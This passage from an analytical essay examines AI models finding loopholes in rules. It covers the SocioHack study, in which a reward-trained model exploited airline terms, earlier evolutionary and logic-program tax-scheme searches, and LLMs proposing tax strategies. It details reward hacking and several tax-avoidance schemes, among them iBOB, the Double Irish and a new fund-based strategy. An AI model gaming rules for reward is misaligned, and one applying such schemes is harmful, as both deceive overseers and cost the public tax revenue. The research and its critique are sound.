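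Liu and colleagues also asked the policy model to predict which plan in a pair would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and they take this as evidence that the model was not simply exploiting Gemini's preferences. The evidence is weak, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, whether or not the model could have predicted the score.

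### The missing condition

Every method in the comparison gave the model points to maximise, except the direct request to hack the system, which told it to look for loopholes. No condition asked the model simply to do the task and obey the rules. SocioHack therefore can't show how many loopholes the model would have used without a score.

The share of loopholes recovered is also the wrong measure for that question, because it counts a loophole if any one of 60 plans uses it. Suppose each plan independently has a 1% chance of using a particular loophole. The chance that at least one plan uses it is

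1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

A model could therefore find almost half of the known loopholes while using each one in only 1% of its plans. To measure how readily it exploits rules, researchers would have to calculate the share of its plans that use a loophole.

An experiment could separate the effect of a rule from that of a score by giving the same model the same airline terms with three different instructions and testing each instruction with and without training.

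| Instruction | Reward if trained |
|---|---|
| Reach the city and keep to the terms | 1 for a plan that does both, otherwise 0 |
| Reach the city for at most $300 and keep to the terms | 1 for a plan that does all three, otherwise 0 |
| Reach the city and keep to the terms; every dollar saved earns a point | the points, or 0 if the plan breaks the terms |

SocioHack tested only something like the instruction with points. If the model used loopholes just as often when asked only to reach the city and keep to the terms, the loopholes would be easy enough to use by accident. If the $300 limit produced as many loopholes as the points did, a demanding rule would be enough to make the model exploit the terms. If loopholes were common only with points, the graded score would be responsible. Because the $300 limit and the points both depend on the price, comparing them would separate the effect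 of the specification's form from the effect of the choice of proxy.

The rules would have to stay the same throughout the experiment. If loopholes were patched along the way, the rules would tighten fastest in whichever condition produced the most exploits, and the model would then face different rules in each condition. The judges should not know which instruction produced a plan. They should also count useful, honest plans, since a model could avoid every loophole by proposing nothing.

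If a language model decided whether each plan complied, a model trained on the rules alone might still learn to write plans that only looked compliant. People would need to check a sample of the plans for this.

### Evolving tax schemes

Earlier programs searched for loopholes in tax law without a language model. Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms*, started with random sequences of transactions, kept those that saved the most tax, and combined and altered them to produce the next generation. They wanted to see whether this process would rediscover iBOB, a known American scheme.

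In their example, Mr Jones controls a partnership, JonesCo. It owns 99% of another partnership, NewCo, which owns a hotel worth $200. For tax purposes the hotel cost $120, so selling it would produce a taxable gain of $80. The scheme has three steps:

1. A family trust that Jones also controls buys JonesCo's share of NewCo with a $198 promissory note.
2. Tax law lets NewCo raise the trust's share of the hotel's recorded cost to $198, to match this price.
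3. NewCo sells the hotel to an outsider for $200, and Jones has no gain to report. The trust never pays the note, so JonesCo reports no gain either.

The program sometimes found iBOB, but most of its best schemes were much cruder. In one, Jones bought the hotel from his own partnership with a promissory note, defaulted on the note and sold the hotel. Warner and colleagues call this absurd, but they had not written a rule against it.

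They then reduced the score of any scheme that exchanged the hotel for a promissory note or involved trades between connected parties. This almost eliminated the crude schemes and raised the number of runs that produced iBOB, a subtler exploit, to nearly 20 in 100.

Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, made the audits evolve too. Each audit policy divided one point among several kinds of suspicious transaction, and a scheme's audit score *s* was the total for the transactions it contained. A scheme that created a deductible loss *d* had the value

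*d*(1 − *s*).

The schemes evolved to raise this value and the audits to lower it. When no audit could detect iBOB, it emerged in 34 of 100 runs. When audits could detect every profitable type of scheme, none spread. In a third experiment, each audit policy had to ignore one type of transaction, as an understaffed office might. Schemes that used the ignored type spread quickly, the audits slowly adapted, and then other schemes took over.

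These programs needed only a list of permitted transactions, a value to raise and a way to vary their plans, not an understanding of what tax law was for. Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model greatly simplifies tax law, and they limited the possible transactions to help the search. The results show how exploitation can arise, but not how often a search of the full tax code would succeed.

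### From company structures to new tax strategies

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated selected tax and company laws into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their program could create subsidiaries in different countries and move or license a patent between them. It searched for the structures with the highest profit after tax.

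The structures compared all earned the same revenue in the same four countries, so large differences in profit had to come from tax and legal arrangements. When the structures were ranked by profit, it rose in sharp steps rather than smoothly. The most profitable group used two Dutch provisions about 2.9 times per structure on average, compared with at most 0.6 times in the other groups.

Another program then looked for what the profitable structures had in common. It found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to others. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The researchers had chosen laws and countries relevant to that scheme, so the task was much easier than searching an entire legal system. They consider translating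 laws into code the main obstacle, because language models still made too many mistakes.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave language models the legal text itself rather than a translation of it. They collected 36 known American tax strategies and gave two models the starting facts, the goals and the relevant laws for each one. A tax expert then graded the strategies the models proposed. The top grade meant that a plan works legally and is commercially realistic. OpenAI's o1-preview earned it on 11 of the 36, and Claude 3.5 on 7.

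One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a shared fund that makes two opposite bets, so one loses exactly what the other gains. Suppose the taxpayer owns 80% of the fund when it takes a $100 loss. Other investors then add money, and the taxpayer's share falls to 20% before the fund takes its $100 gain. The taxpayer can deduct an $80 loss and must report only $20 of gain, although the fund has broken even.

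The models were much worse at recognising strategies that would fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that the strategy could not work. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 20 of the 36 altered strategies potentially viable, and OpenAI's o3 accepted 12. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better at both tasks.

Liu and colleagues distinguish such studies from their own because the earlier prompts openly asked for tax strategies, whereas SocioHack's prompts asked only for points. This matters for safety because a filter that looks for harmful requests would miss SocioHack's prompts. The difference is less relevant to comparing rules with scores, since the researchers in all these studies supplied both the rules and a reason to get round them.

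### Searching a rule before it takes effect

A government could use the same methods to find loopholes in a draft law. Liu and colleagues propose using reward training to test rules before they take effect, with experts checking what the model finds. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their strategies with researchers at the US tax authority but published only five, so as not to help people avoid tax.

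A related approach, described in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), looks for contradictions in tax law. Language models help translate the law into Prolog, and a logic program then checks it. The study concludes that language models need this logical step to detect inconsistencies reliably. The approach would not find every loophole, because consistent rules can still fail to serve their purpose.

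One reason to search for loopholes before a law takes effect is that a legislature may need years to pass an amendment, while a model may find the next gap in minutes. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 460*, expects automated systems to exploit so many official procedures that the effect will be a kind of "institutional DDoS", named after attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic.

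Checking the loopholes a model proposes would be expensive. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of expert work to construct and verify each known strategy, and many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, checking 60 plausible loopholes could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Finding no loopholes would not prove that the law has none, since even the trained model in SocioHack missed almost 40% of the historical loopholes.

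Amendments can also forbid too much. Fratrič and colleagues advise policymakers to target only the most serious schemes, because a rule based on a limited simulation may also restrict legitimate businesses. Drafters could guard against this by keeping a list of ordinary plans the law should allow and checking that every new version still allows them.
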